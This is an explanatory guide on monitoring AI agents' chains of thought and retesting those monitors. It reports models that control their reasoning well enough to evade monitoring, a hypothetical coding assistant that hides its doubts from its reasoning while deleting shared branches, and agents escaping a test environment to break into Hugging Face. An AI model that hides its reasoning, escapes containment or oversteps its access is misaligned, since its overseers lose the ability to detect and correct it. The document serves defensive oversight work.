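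Findings about chains of thought can also go out of date quickly. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported a study in which most models followed instructions about their reasoning text, such as avoiding a certain word, less than 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, made them worse at following these instructions. Six months later, OpenAI found that Astra was much better at following such instructions than earlier models and improved during reinforcement learning, which could make it easier to evade monitoring.

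### Graders that read the reasoning

During reinforcement learning, automated graders often decide which outputs earn a reward. If a grader can read the chain of thought, the model can earn more reward by writing reasoning that the grader scores highly. The coding assistant might learn to leave its doubt about the shared server out of its reasoning and still delete the branches. A monitor reading its chain of thought would then have less evidence and raise fewer alerts, even though the assistant's behaviour had not improved.

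For this reason, OpenAI proposes in its guidelines of 29 September 2026 that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers have let graders see it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training its Mythos model. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

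Graders also accidentally read the reasoning of some recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Accidental grading therefore doesn't prove that a model's chains of thought have become less informative, but it is a good reason to retest them.

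A model's reasoning can become less informative even when graders are kept away from it. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading pressure acted on Astra's chains of thought, yet their monitorability fell. A team that rents its model can't inspect the training, so it should retest with every new version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment.

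### A retest routine

The team can divide the work into four parts:

1. Keep a fixed set of known oversteps and harmless commands.
2. Label fresh samples from live traffic.
3. Decide in advance which events trigger a full rerun.
4. Record the version of everything that affects a score.

The fixed set should include past incidents as well as planted cases. OpenAI built evaluations from failures it had observed in a long-running model, and found that better performance on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in deployment.

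The team can replay the set's saved transcripts to test whether the monitor still catches old oversteps, or run the original requests again to test whether the new assistant's explanations still reveal what it is doing. The second test may produce fewer usable cases, because only requests on which the new assistant oversteps count towards recall. If it oversteps on 60 of 200 requests, recall is calculated from those 60.

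Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports a replay of the first type. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. With the new monitors, OpenAI's security team would have received an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. But OpenAI strengthened its monitors after this incident, so the replay is good evidence that they would catch a repeat but weak evidence about new kinds of failure.

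Fresh samples can uncover new failures if they include commands that raised no alert. OpenAI's probes screen most activity first, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a random 5% of the activity they clear still goes to an AI reviewer. If the coding assistant's monitor missed 30 oversteps in a million commands, a 5% sample would contain one or two on average and would have a 21% chance of containing none (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). Random sampling at this rate can reveal a new problem but gives only a rough estimate of recall.

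| Trigger | What to run |
|---|---|
| New model version | The full with-and-without test, using newly generated explanations |
| New batch size, number format or serving software | The same requests under both setups, compared case by case |
| New judge or metric | The new version on saved outputs |
| Unusual number of alerts, or a new type of request | A fresh labelled sample, then a full rerun if recall or the false positive rate has changed |
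| Missed overstep that a user reports | Similar cases, followed by a full rerun if the monitor misses those too |

The number of alerts will vary from week to week by chance alone. If the monitor normally raises 100 a week and the alerts are independent, most weeks will have between 80 and 120.

For each test, the team should record the assistant's version and reasoning effort, the serving setup, the monitor's instructions and threshold, the metric's formula, and the judge's exact version. It should also save the outputs and labels so that it can run a new judge on the old chains.

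### How many cases to test

Suppose the monitor catches 90 of 100 planted oversteps. The 95% interval for its recall is about 83% to 94%, so catching 86 of 100 at the next retest would be weak evidence of a decline.

To plan a comparison between two periods, the team can use an approximate formula for the number of cases in each:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the old recall and p₂ is the lowest recall the team would tolerate. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ if it has happened. For a fall from 90% to 80%, n is 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196, or about 200 cases in each period. With only 100 in each, the team would miss such a fall about half the time. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 680 in each period.

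These are numbers of oversteps, which are rare in live traffic, so the team will have to plant most of its cases.

Replaying the same cases requires fewer cases than testing on new ones. If the monitor newly misses 12% of the cases and newly catches 2%, recall falls by 10 percentage points, and about 110 cases are enough to detect this with 80% power. However, the result applies only to cases like those in the set.

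The team also needs enough cases in each condition that matters. If long sessions make up a third of the set and recall falls from 90% to 80% only in those sessions, overall recall falls by 3.3 points. Detecting that drop in the overall figure would take about 1,450 cases in each period, while testing long sessions separately would take about 200 long sessions in each.

Frequent retests will produce some false warnings. If nothing has changed, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false warning (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). The team should repeat the test on new cases before replacing a monitor because of one bad result.
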